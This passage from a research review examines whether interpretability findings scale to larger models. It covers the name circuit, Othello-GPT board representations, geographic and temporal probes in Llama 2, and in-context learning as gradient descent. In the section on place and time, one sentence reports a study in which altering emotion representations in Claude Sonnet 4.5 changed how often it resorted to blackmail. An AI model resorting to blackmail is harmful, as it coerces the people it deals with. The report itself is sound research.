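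In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argued that most self-repair works like the subtraction in this example. They varied the strength of an upstream signal gradually instead of deleting it, and measured how much a downstream part contributed to the right answer:

```
E(λ) = own + γ·λ
```

Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. The constant "own" is what the part contributes regardless of the signal. If γ is negative, the part is a counterweight, which opposes the signal in the intact model and does so less as the signal weakens. In Rushing and Nanda's example, own is 0 and γ is −0.7x. The contribution of a true backup, which switches on only when something breaks, would instead stay flat at first as the signal weakens, then rise.

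Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judging statements true or false. Of 81 downstream directions, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two others fairly well. Of the ten heads their intervention could reach in GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights.

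If this is right, "backup" is a misleading name for those seven heads, because they are already active before anyone removes anything. Ablations would also be easier to interpret, since a researcher could measure γ and correct for it. But three of the ten heads didn't fit this explanation, and the researchers had picked the directions in the larger models for having weights that pointed to words for truth or falsehood. Nobody has repeated the test on the name task in a larger model.

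### GPT-2 medium and the Pythia models

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the circuit in GPT-2 medium, which is about three times as large as GPT-2 small. They found every component that Wang and colleagues had described, but one had a different role. The negative head in GPT-2 medium attends only to the second mention of the subject and lowers the logit of that name, which helps the model. By their measure, it was the most important head.

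They then gave GPT-2 medium a task that looks quite different. The prompt lists three objects with their colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of one of them. Of the 32 most important heads for this task, 25 were also among the most important for the name task. The main difference was in the middle step, where the model used "content gatherer" heads, which steer the mover heads towards the right answer, instead of S-inhibition heads, which steer them away from a wrong one.

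GPT-2 medium named the right colour only 49.6 per cent of the time. Its S-inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the name task, and accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. The mover heads responded as expected from the name circuit. This result is stronger evidence than the overlap in heads, which depends on the researchers' threshold for importance. It suggests that the last two steps are a general mechanism for choosing among options in the text, which Wang and colleagues had found in one task.

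*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed the circuit through training in Pythia models of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each step of the algorithm, it measured the damage from ablating the expected heads as a share of the damage from ablating everything that could affect that step. The share was generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that write the answer. These shares stayed steady once the circuit had formed.

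The individual heads were much less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, while other heads took its place. That model also had no duplicate token heads in its circuit, though the larger ones did. As in GPT-2 medium, the heads that lower a name's logit helped by lowering the wrong name's. GPT-2 small, where these heads lower the right name's logit, may be the exception.

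A score of 50 per cent also leaves room for other mechanisms to play a large part. Tigges and colleagues looked for head types they already knew, so an unfamiliar mechanism working alongside the familiar one would show up only as a shortfall in the score. They built their circuits to reach at least 80 per cent of the model's performance, so the 80 per cent figure doesn't independently confirm the original 87 per cent. The two largest Pythia models, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, also learn the task, but the circuit search required too much computation to run on them. All these models also have the same design and training set. *Architecture, Not Scale* uses the same task to compare Pythia with the Qwen2.5 family.

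### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

The methods used to trace the name circuit might still work in models so large that no one has traced the circuit in them. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried them on Chinchilla, a closed research model from Google DeepMind with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They chose the multiple-choice exam MMLU because answering it involves a step that smaller versions of Chinchilla couldn't do. When a model had to give the letter of the right answer, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 68 per cent and the 7-billion-parameter version scored 26 per cent, about the same as guessing. The researchers studied only how the model gets from the right answer to its letter, not how it knows the answer.

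Forty-five components, 32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers, together accounted for 80 per cent of the direct effect favouring the correct letter. Copying the activations of all 45 from one question into another recovered most of the model's accuracy, so the methods worked at this size.

The most interesting of these parts, the "correct letter" heads, attend from the last token to the letter of the right option and copy it, much as name movers copy a name. Each letter comes before its answer text, and a transformer can't send information to earlier tokens, so the position of the letter "B" contains no information about the text of option B. Other heads, the content gatherers, first bring information about the right answer to the last token. The correct letter heads then use that information to find the matching letter.

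Lieberum and colleagues next asked what information these heads compare. They could compress that information into three dimensions without hurting performance, and guessed that those dimensions encoded "the Nth item in a list". If so, the heads should still work when the options have other labels. Changing the punctuation between options made little difference. With random capital letters in place of A, B, C and D, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The three dimensions therefore represent partly a position in a list and partly the particular letters A to D.

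The researchers could say which heads mattered, and roughly what they did, in a model more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small. Their description of what the heads represent worked well enough for ordinary exam questions but not for slightly unusual ones. They also had no satisfying explanation for why the two identified parts with the largest direct effect on the answer had a much smaller total effect.

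### Algorithmic cores

If the heads that perform a task change during training and differ between models, comparing lists of heads may be the wrong approach. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) instead looks for an "algorithmic core", a small set of directions in a model's activations through which the model performs the task, regardless of which heads write to them.

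To extract a core, Schiffman records the activations at one place in the network on many prompts, as the rows of a matrix H, with their average subtracted. A second matrix, J, holds the gradients, which give how much the output would change if each activation changed slightly. A standard decomposition of their product,

```
H Jᵀ = U Σ Vᵀ
```

ranks patterns by two things at once: how much the activations vary along a direction, and how much the output depends on it. The top r patterns give the r directions of the core. A direction that varies a lot but doesn't affect the answer ranks low, and so does one that could affect the answer but never varies.

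Two ablations then test whether the core is sufficient and necessary. Let P h be the part of an activation h that lies within the core. The core is sufficient if the model still does the task when P h replaces h, and necessary if performance falls to near chance when the remainder, h − P h, replaces h.

Schiffman first tried this on three one-layer transformers trained on the same simple random process from different starting weights. Each had a three-dimensional core that passed both tests. The cores were almost perpendicular to one another but carried nearly the same information.

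For the name task, Schiffman used six models: GPT-2 small, medium and large, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. A core at the last token alone was sufficient but not necessary, since removing it left most of the ability intact. Schiffman then extracted cores at two places, the repeated name and the last token. The smallest pairs that passed both tests had 16 to 143 dimensions in total, or 1.6 to 4.8 per cent of the width of the model's residual stream. The table gives results on new sentences and names, on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means that the model reliably picks the wrong name:

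| Intervention | Range over the six models |
|---|---|
| Keep only the two cores | Above 0.99 |
| Reverse the core at either place | Below 0.07 |
| Remove both cores | 0.53 to 0.69 |

At the top of the last range, some ability survives, so "necessary" is only approximately true.

The task guarantees part of this result. Schiffman's paired prompts differ only in which name is repeated, so any transformer that solves them must carry that difference from the repeated name to the last token. Finding the task's information at those two positions is therefore weak evidence for a shared algorithm. It is more surprising that the information fits into so few dimensions.

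The best evidence for shared structure comes from the link between the repeated name and the last token. Schiffman fitted a linear map from the core at the repeated name to the core at the last token, then replaced the first core with the one from the partner prompt. On average, a model's own map predicted 77 per cent of the resulting change at the last token. A map borrowed from another model predicted 60 per cent when Schiffman first aligned the two models' activations, and none of the change when the alignment was scrambled.

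The cores are consistent with the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, in which S-inhibition heads carry information from the repeated name to the last token. But a linear map only relates inputs to outputs, so it doesn't establish that Qwen2.5 32B detects a duplicate, suppresses it and copies the other name, or that the same kinds of attention heads carry out these steps. Schiffman accepts that necessity, sufficiency and control don't fully describe a mechanism.

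### Verdicts

The list of heads has **held in part** at levels 2 and 3. Name movers and S-inhibition heads recur in GPT-2 medium and in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, but the heads that lower a name's logit have a different role in these models, and one model does the task without duplicate token heads. Whether a similarly small share of heads would recover 87 per cent of a larger model's performance on the same faithfulness test is **untested**.

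The algorithm has **held in kind** at level 2, and at level 3 in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, where ablations support each of its steps. In the 8- to 32-billion-parameter models that Schiffman studied, the individual steps are **untested**, although the cores are compatible with them. No one has published a test in a production model, so the list of heads and the algorithm are **untested** at level 4.

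The method has **held in part** in Chinchilla, which is comparable in size to the larger open models at level 3. Patching and attention patterns identified the important parts, but the explanation of what those parts represent failed when the labels changed. The method is **untested** at level 4 on either task.

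## Board states in Othello: from a game-playing network to world models in language models

In the name task, the answer is a word in the prompt, but the next legal move in Othello depends on where the pieces are, which a list of moves never states directly. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used Othello to ask whether a network that learns only to predict sequences also builds an internal model of what produced them. Their network, Othello-GPT, became a common test case in the debate about whether language models have "world models".

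### A network that saw only moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can therefore change many squares, and the colours of the discs determine which moves are legal.

Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that a player can fill (the other four are occupied at the start). Li and colleagues gave it no rules and no information about which squares are next to each other. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games from a collection of about 140,000.

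On new games, the top prediction of the version trained on random games was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the one trained on championship games and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was only 0.02 per cent. The test sequences were not in this copy's training data, though some of the same boards may have appeared there through other orders of play.

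The researchers then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20 per cent of squares, while probes with a hidden layer, which can pick up more complicated patterns, were wrong on only 1.7 per cent when reading the network's best layer. Such a probe might work out the board from the moves by itself, but the same kind of probe was wrong about 26 per cent of the time on a network with random weights, so training had made the board much easier to read.

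To test whether the network uses the board state, the researchers kept the input moves the same and changed the activations until the probe's output changed for one square. They then compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's N most likely moves, counting each legal move it missed and each illegal move it included as an error. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked at least as well on boards that no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the study's strongest result, because the network can't have memorised the legal moves for a position that never occurs.

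### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probes had failed. The network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. The two are related by

```
colour = owner × turn
```

where owner is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", turn is 1 if black moves next and −1 if white does, and colour is 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can add owner and turn, but it can't multiply them. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty", accuracy reached 99.6 per cent, whereas their linear probes for colour never did better than 75 per cent.

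With the right labels, editing the board required only adding a vector to the activations:

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

In larger models too, a probe can fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels, even though the network represents the information in a simple way.

### What the experiments establish

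Researchers have drawn conclusions of very different strength from these results. The probes show that the board can be read from the network's activations, and the edits show that the network uses the board to choose moves. The claim that the network has a world model, which Li and colleagues define as an understandable model of the process that produces the sequences, goes further. They concluded, fairly cautiously, that Othello-GPT maintains a representation of the board, and asked whether models of natural language would have anything similar.

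Whether "world model" is the right name is a question of construct validity. According to Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A successful probe shows only that the state carries the information, but the edits are good evidence that Othello-GPT meets the other three conditions too.

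However, a network that represents the board doesn't necessarily have a model of the game. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish understanding the current state of the world from understanding the principles that unify many facts. In Othello, the state is the position of the discs, and the main principle is the rule for trapping and flipping them. A network could track the position by applying a compact version of that rule or by combining many special cases, and the probes and edits could give the same results either way.

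### Many local rules

In 2024, researchers trying to trace how Othello-GPT computes the board state found mostly rules for special cases. One neuron is active when a player has just moved to A4 and B4 and C4 already have discs. It pushes the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's, but it doesn't do the same for this pattern elsewhere on the board. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the result.

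The same researchers found 610 neurons that each detect, almost perfectly, a group of disc patterns that make one move legal. Ablating such neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of that move by only 1.5 per cent on average, which suggests that many of them contribute to each prediction. This resembles the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues described for arithmetic. The work was an interim report, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the network also has a single compact algorithm.

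Othello-GPT may have too few layers to update the board after every move, as a person would. Nanda and colleagues point out that this would take a transformer one layer per move, up to 60 for a full game. They also found that, from about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often identifies the legal moves before the layer where the whole board becomes readable. Editing its internal board still changed its moves late in the game, so the network seems to use both the board and shortcuts.

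### Do sequence models learn the underlying laws?

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks learn the laws behind their data, rather than whether they represent states. They argue that a network that has learned these laws should use them when learning a related task from a few examples. They contrast Kepler, who could predict the planets' orbits, with Newton, whose laws explained the orbits and much else.

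They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² is the share of variance explained, so 1 is perfect). They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. For five samples of solar systems they got five different formulas, including these:

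```
true law:         F ∝ m1·m2 / r²
second sample:    F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m1))
fourth sample:    F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m1)
```

Here m1 and m2 are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search has to return some formula, so the cosines don't show that the network computes them. But the network's predictions clearly didn't follow Newton's law. The test was feasible, since a simple method given the true masses and positions recovered the correct law all five times.

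In a test on Othello, researchers assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on 100 labelled games. A network that generalises from the board should give the same answer to two lists of moves that lead to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer already trained on Othello moves scored 0.703 on this measure, and one that started from random weights scored 0.708. The transformer already trained on Othello moves did worse than the other at giving different answers to different boards, scoring 0.624 against 0.843.

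Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks generalise from the set of legal next moves rather than from the board. When they trained a network of another type to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still recovered "enough of" the board to give the correct legal moves.

These results are compatible with the earlier edits, which showed what the network uses in its original task. Further training on 100 examples shows what a network readily reuses, and Othello-GPT could depend on the board when predicting moves without relying on it for something new. The Othello test also covered only the first ten moves of a game. Still, the evidence is against the hope that a world model will help a network in unfamiliar situations, because that would require the network to reuse it.

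Whether a network learns a world model also depends on its training data. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, measured whether a network treats move sequences alike when they lead to the same state and distinguishes those that lead to different states. By these measures, an Othello network trained on random games recovered the true world model, but one trained on championship games did not. Ordinary text is probably more like the championship games, since people don't choose their sentences at random from all those the rules of language allow.

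### Othello again, in larger models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello moves, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on all of the roughly 20 million random games, every model had a top prediction that was illegal less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent. Yuan and Søgaard could also map one model's internal representations of the game closely onto another's, which they consider stronger evidence for a world model than the original probes.

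However, this work repeats the toy task in larger networks. The models learned from the same lists of moves as Othello-GPT, so their agreement is weak evidence of what they had learned from text. Earlier training on language often made them worse at the task. With the full set of championship games, 13.6 per cent of GPT-2's predictions were illegal if it had first learned language, compared with 5.6 per cent if it had not, although Mistral did slightly better with language training than without it.

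In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models, some of which had already learned from text, to give the final order of a set of objects after a series of shuffles. Patching and probes indicated that the models combine neighbouring shuffles, then combine the results, so that eight shuffles take about three rounds instead of eight. Some models first use a shortcut that rules out half of the possible orders. This shows how a transformer can track a changing situation with few layers, but the models learned this method from an artificial task, and nobody has shown that they track events in a story the same way.

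### Place and time in Llama 2

The best-known search for a world model in language models trained on ordinary text is three years old. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of tens of thousands of places, people and works through the Llama 2 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of each name to predict a place's latitude and longitude, or a historical figure's year of death. They concluded that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model", but not a dynamic, causal one.

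A probe can make a model's internal map look more detailed than it is. If the model represents only which country a place is in, the probe can learn where each country lies and put every place at its country's centre. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe. On a measure where 0 is perfect and guessing scores 0.5, the error for the 70-billion-parameter model rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right place. They call this weak evidence that the model itself represents geography.

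Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated two of these tests with static word vectors. A static vector is a fixed list of numbers that summarises which other words a word occurs with, and Barenholtz simply averaged the vectors of the words in each name. The table gives the R² of the probes:

| What the probe predicts | Static word vectors | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
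|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | 0.50 to 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 0.42 to 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

Llama 2 did much better, but mostly at putting places in the right country and people in the right century. None of the representations were good at ordering places within a country or people within a century. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which avoid confusion between people or places with the same name, did as well as Llama 2 7B on year of death.

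*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers an explanation for why language models arrange places in maps and dates in timelines. How often two place names or two dates occur together depends mainly on how far apart the places or dates are, and the paper proves that this is enough to produce this geometry in simple word-vector models. Larger models have similar geometry. Fu and colleagues found that the periodic patterns in models' representations of numbers also come partly from ordinary text.

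A map learned from word statistics can still be a real map, since Othello-GPT learned its board entirely from the statistics of moves. But if averaged word vectors contain much of the same map, then decoding it from a language model's activations is weak evidence that the model has learned more than word associations. The case for a world model therefore depends on whether the model uses the map.

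There is some evidence that language models use their internal representations of time. Gurnee and Tegmark changed the decade Llama 2 7B gave for a famous song, film and book by fixing a single neuron's activation at different values. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) extended this to a whole timeline by fitting a curve through the model's activations for works released between 1950 and 2020. Modell then added the vector for a chosen year while the model completed a sentence about a work's release date, and across 1,400 works this moved the model's answers towards that year. It worked best in layers 8 to 14 of 32 and had no effect from about layer 20 onwards. The strength of the effect varied considerably with the chosen year. Modell also found a curved map of the United States in the model but didn't test whether changing it affects the model's answers.

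But dates and places are fixed facts, whereas an Othello board changes with every move. A closer parallel in ordinary text would be a story in which someone walks from the kitchen to the garden. Researchers would have to read the person's location from the model's activations, change it there, and check whether the rest of the story changes to match.

The nearest evidence from a production model concerns emotions. Barenholtz describes a 2026 study in which Anthropic's researchers could tell which emotion a character in a story was feeling from the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing the model's representations of emotions also affected its own behaviour, such as how often it resorted to blackmail. But static word vectors also worked well for identifying emotions in similar stories that avoided naming them.

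Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of their force experiment on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without being told that the values were forces, and had to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. The experiment tests whether a model can recognise an unnamed quantity from a few numbers, and a model could fail even if it can state Newton's law and apply it when asked. The models are more than a year old, and nobody examined their internals.

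### Verdicts

The claim that researchers can read out what a sequence describes has **held in kind** at level 3. Linear probes recover places and dates from Llama 2, though simple word statistics also contain much of this information. At level 4 the claim has **held in part**, because the evidence covers only characters' emotions.

The claim that the network uses this information has **held in part** at level 3. Changing the date represented in Llama 2 changes its answers, but the evidence on situations that change over a sequence comes from artificial tasks. At level 4 the claim is **untested**. Emotion representations affect Claude's own behavior, but this doesn't show that Claude uses a character's state to work out what happens next.

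The verdict on world models depends on the definition. If a world model is just a representation of the current state that the network uses, Othello-GPT has one, and the verdicts on use apply to larger models. If it must also contain the rules that produce the data, and the network must be able to reuse those rules, the Othello experiments did not establish the claim even for the toy model, and the tests by Vafa and colleagues are evidence against it. The stronger claim is **untested** at levels 3 and 4.

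## In-context learning as gradient descent: from linear regression to pretrained models

Othello-GPT learned which moves are legal from millions of games, but a language model can often learn a new task from a few solved examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In 2022, two groups of researchers proposed that a transformer might do this by using gradient descent to train a much smaller model inside its activations. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, repeatedly changes a model's weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss fastest.

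### One attention layer as one gradient step

Both groups studied linear regression. The prompt contains N examples, each a list of numbers x_i with an answer y_i, and the network has to predict the answer for a new input, x_test. A linear model with weights w predicts w·x, and its loss on the examples is

```
L(w) = (1/2N) Σ_i (w·x_i − y_i)²
```

One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by

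```
Δw = (η/N) Σ_i (y_i − w·x_i) x_i
```

If w starts at zero, the prediction after one step is

```
Δw · x_test = (η/N) Σ_i y_i (x_i · x_test)
```

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) point out that an attention head can compute this sum. The head scores each example by x_i · x_test, multiplies the example's answer by that score, and adds up the results. Ordinary attention first passes the scores through softmax, a function that makes them positive and scales them to sum to 1. The construction uses linear attention, which omits softmax.

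Suppose the examples are x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = 4, the test input is 3, and η is 0.2. The two calculations give the same prediction:

```
gradient step:   Δw = 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1,   prediction = 1 × 3 = 3
attention:       scores 1×3 = 3 and 2×3 = 6,   output = 0.1 × (3×2 + 6×4) = 3
```

The right answer is 6, so one step covers half the distance. The layer also updates the examples, by subtracting from each answer what the new w already predicts, which leaves 1 and 2. A second identical layer then adds 0.1 × (3×1 + 6×2) = 1.5, for a total of 4.5, just as a second gradient step would. The network never stores w, because it changes the data instead. (In the published construction the prediction builds up with a minus sign, which the output matrix removes.)

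### What trained networks learned

The construction only shows that suitable weights exist. To find out whether training produces them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of new regression problems, each with ten examples of ten numbers each. The trained layer performed as well as one gradient step with the best learning rate. After a simple correction for scale, its weights matched the construction, and a layer with weights halfway between the trained and constructed ones performed equally well. The match in weights is strong evidence that training produces the construction, because different algorithms can give the same outputs but are unlikely to have the same weights.

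The evidence for deeper networks is weaker. These networks did better than plain gradient descent, so von Oswald and colleagues compared them with a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps. The variant fitted a five-layer network almost perfectly, but only after the researchers tuned ten extra parameters. The test with halfway weights also no longer worked with the simple correction, and the match was worse with softmax attention.

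Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved that a transformer with softmax attention and MLPs can carry out a gradient step too. It can also compute ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights. They then trained transformers of different depths and compared their predictions with those of standard methods:

| Layers | Closest method |
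|---|---|
| 1 | One gradient step, though the fit was poor |
| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | Ordinary least squares |

Akyürek and colleagues compared the deeper networks only with a single step of gradient descent or a single pass through the examples, so these results don't rule out gradient descent that runs for longer. Gradient descent that starts at zero and runs for many steps converges to the least-squares solution, so the predictions alone can't distinguish it from a direct calculation of that solution. Even among toy models, the gradient-descent account is well supported only for shallow networks with linear attention.

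### What the toy setting assumes

The networks in these experiments differ from a pretrained language model in several ways:

| | Toy regression | Pretrained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Every sequence is a regression problem like those in the test | Next-token prediction on ordinary text |
| Input | Real numbers, usually with x and y in the same token | Words, with each example spread over many tokens |
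| Attention | Linear in the clearest results | Softmax |
| Weights | Built by hand or trained for this one task | Trained for everything in the text |

Von Oswald and colleagues relaxed one of these assumptions by putting x and y in separate tokens. A two-layer network with softmax in its first layer learned to use that layer to join each x with its y, much as a previous-token head does, and matched one step of gradient descent.

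Economic experiments such as the dictator game also put people in situations they rarely meet elsewhere, but the players bring habits from ordinary life. The Orma, for example, likened a public goods game to the *harambee*. The toy transformers were trained only on the task they were tested on, so the experiments show what a transformer learns when solving regression problems is the only way to lower its loss. A transformer trained on text, where such problems are rare, may learn something quite different.

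Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object mainly to this mismatch. They also argue that real weight matrices are far less sparse than the constructed ones. At the size of LLaMA-7B, an open model from 2023, more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in two of the constructed matrices would be zero. This argument is weaker than it looks, because only certain products of the matrices have to match, and a model that stored x and y along different directions in the residual stream could do the same calculation with hardly any zeros.

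### The test on LLaMA-7B

Shen and colleagues then compared the two kinds of learning directly. They gave LLaMA-7B up to eight solved examples of a classification task, such as sorting news stories by topic. Separately, they fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on the same examples by gradient descent and tested it without any examples in the prompt. In some runs they trained only the W_V matrix of one layer, where the toy construction places the inner model. They used three measures:

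- **Accuracy:** how often the most probable token was the right label.
- **Token overlap:** how many of the ten most probable tokens the two methods had in common.
- **Overlap cosine similarity:** how closely the probabilities of those shared tokens agreed, with a penalty for tokens that were not shared.

The prompted and fine-tuned models differed clearly on all three. Prompting was usually more accurate. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42 per cent accuracy on the news task, and 512 examples raised it only to 69 per cent. Reordering the examples in a prompt also changed the results less than switching from prompting to fine-tuning did.

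The accuracy gap is good evidence that prompting differs from ordinary fine-tuning. The overlap measures are less convincing, because copies of the model fine-tuned with different settings also mostly overlapped little with one another. Prompting could therefore score low even if it were some version of gradient descent. The fine-tuning also ran for 200 passes, far more steps than the model has layers.

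Shen and colleagues also point out that gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order, while a prompted model's answers change when the examples are rearranged. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, reply that training on one example at a time removes this difference in principle. Shen and colleagues tested methods that update in sequence and found them much less sensitive to order than prompting. This makes simple sequential gradient descent an unlikely explanation of in-context learning too, although other parts of the model could cause the order effects.

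Shen and colleagues call the equivalence an open hypothesis, partly because they couldn't search every part of LLaMA-7B for an inner model.

### Two meanings of gradient descent

Deutch and colleagues noticed that researchers were using the same term for two different claims. In the regression experiments, the transformer improves a small linear model whose gradient is easy to compute. Damai Dai and colleagues, however, claimed that prompting resembles fine-tuning the whole transformer, and reported that both cause similar internal changes in language models. Deutch and colleagues call this second claim the strong version, and they re-examined it in a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

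They found that Dai's team had normalised the activations in a way that could give two large, unrelated random changes a similarity of 0.25. After correcting this, they repeated the comparison on networks that had never been trained. Averaged over five datasets, the similarities (where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated) were:

| Network | Change in attention output | Change in attention scores |
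|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Untrained, apart from embeddings and layer normalisation | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

An untrained network can't have learned to learn from examples, so the attention outputs are no evidence for the strong version. The attention scores somewhat favour the trained model, but not on every dataset.

The strong version also has a problem with information flow. When a model processes a prompt, each layer receives information only from earlier layers, but in ordinary fine-tuning, the change to a layer's weights also depends on later layers. Deutch and colleagues tried a version of gradient descent in which each layer learns only from its own prediction of the next token. Over six datasets, average similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for the outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for the scores. These values are still low, and the researchers couldn't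 rule out that larger weight changes explain the increase. The information-flow problem doesn't affect the regression account, since a single layer can compute the gradient of a linear model.

### Combining tasks the model already knows

If language models don't fine-tune themselves on the examples in the prompt, they may instead recognise a task they met in training. In *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative" with unrelated words, so the tasks were almost certainly not in the training text. With 32 examples, the largest model still scored above 80 per cent on average, so it was doing more than recognising a familiar task.

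Li and colleagues then kept the labels unchanged and altered the words of the inputs by a fixed rule. The model scored at or below the chance level of 41 per cent, while a simple classifier trained on the same examples reached about 50 per cent. They take this as evidence that the model doesn't run a general learning algorithm. But von Oswald and colleagues had proposed that larger transformers apply gradient descent to features computed by their MLPs. Altering the words would destroy those features, so a model that learned this way would also fail the test.

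Another experiment compared the 70-billion-parameter model with linear regression at learning which word stands for which label. Regression trained by gradient descent on the model's token embeddings was almost perfect. On the dataset with the most labels, the language model scored only 59.8 per cent, and its scores did not correlate with regression's. The lack of correlation means little, because the regression scores hardly varied. The gap in accuracy is better evidence that the model doesn't do gradient descent directly on its token embeddings.

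Li and colleagues conclude that the model combines tasks it already knows, for example by judging a review's sentiment and then translating the label. In support, they found that the model tended to do better on altered tasks when it could also learn the label translation alone, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.42. It also learned natural translations more easily. On one dataset, it scored 95.8 per cent when each label was replaced with a synonym, compared with 59.8 per cent for random words. Function vector heads, which pass on a compact representation of a task, would fit this account well.

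The explanation is plausible but hard to refute. A chain of synonyms can lead from "positive" to "tang", so almost any translation can count as a combination of familiar steps. The evidence also comes from one family of models, now three years old.

### The prompt as a weight update

More recent work has revived the idea in another form. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that a prompt's effect on a transformer block is equivalent to a change in the block's MLP weights. Let a be the attention layer's output at the last token without the prompt, a_C the output with it, and W the first matrix of the MLP. The required change is

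```
ΔW = W (a_C − a) aᵀ / |a|²
```

Multiplying a by the new matrix gives (W + ΔW) a = W a + W (a_C − a) = W a_C, which is exactly what W outputs when the prompt is present. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to any token position and any block.

*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extends it to the designs of current open models and checks it on Gemma 3 and Falcon. In 32-bit arithmetic, Gemma 3 produced the same tokens with changed weights and no prompt as it had with the original weights and the prompt. The researchers had to calculate a new weight change for every token, using activations from a run that included the prompt.

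The mathematics is correct, but it is not evidence that these models learn by gradient descent. The mathematics holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network that learns nothing from examples. Dherin and colleagues rewrite the successive changes as gradient steps, but acknowledge that any series of additions can take that form. They also found that the changes resembled those from real fine-tuning, but only in a transformer trained on linear regression. Goldwaser and colleagues say their result doesn't imply a transformer carries out this learning algorithm.

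### Verdicts

A transformer *can* learn from its prompt by gradient descent. This is a mathematical result that nobody has refuted, and von Oswald and colleagues found the mechanism in trained weights.

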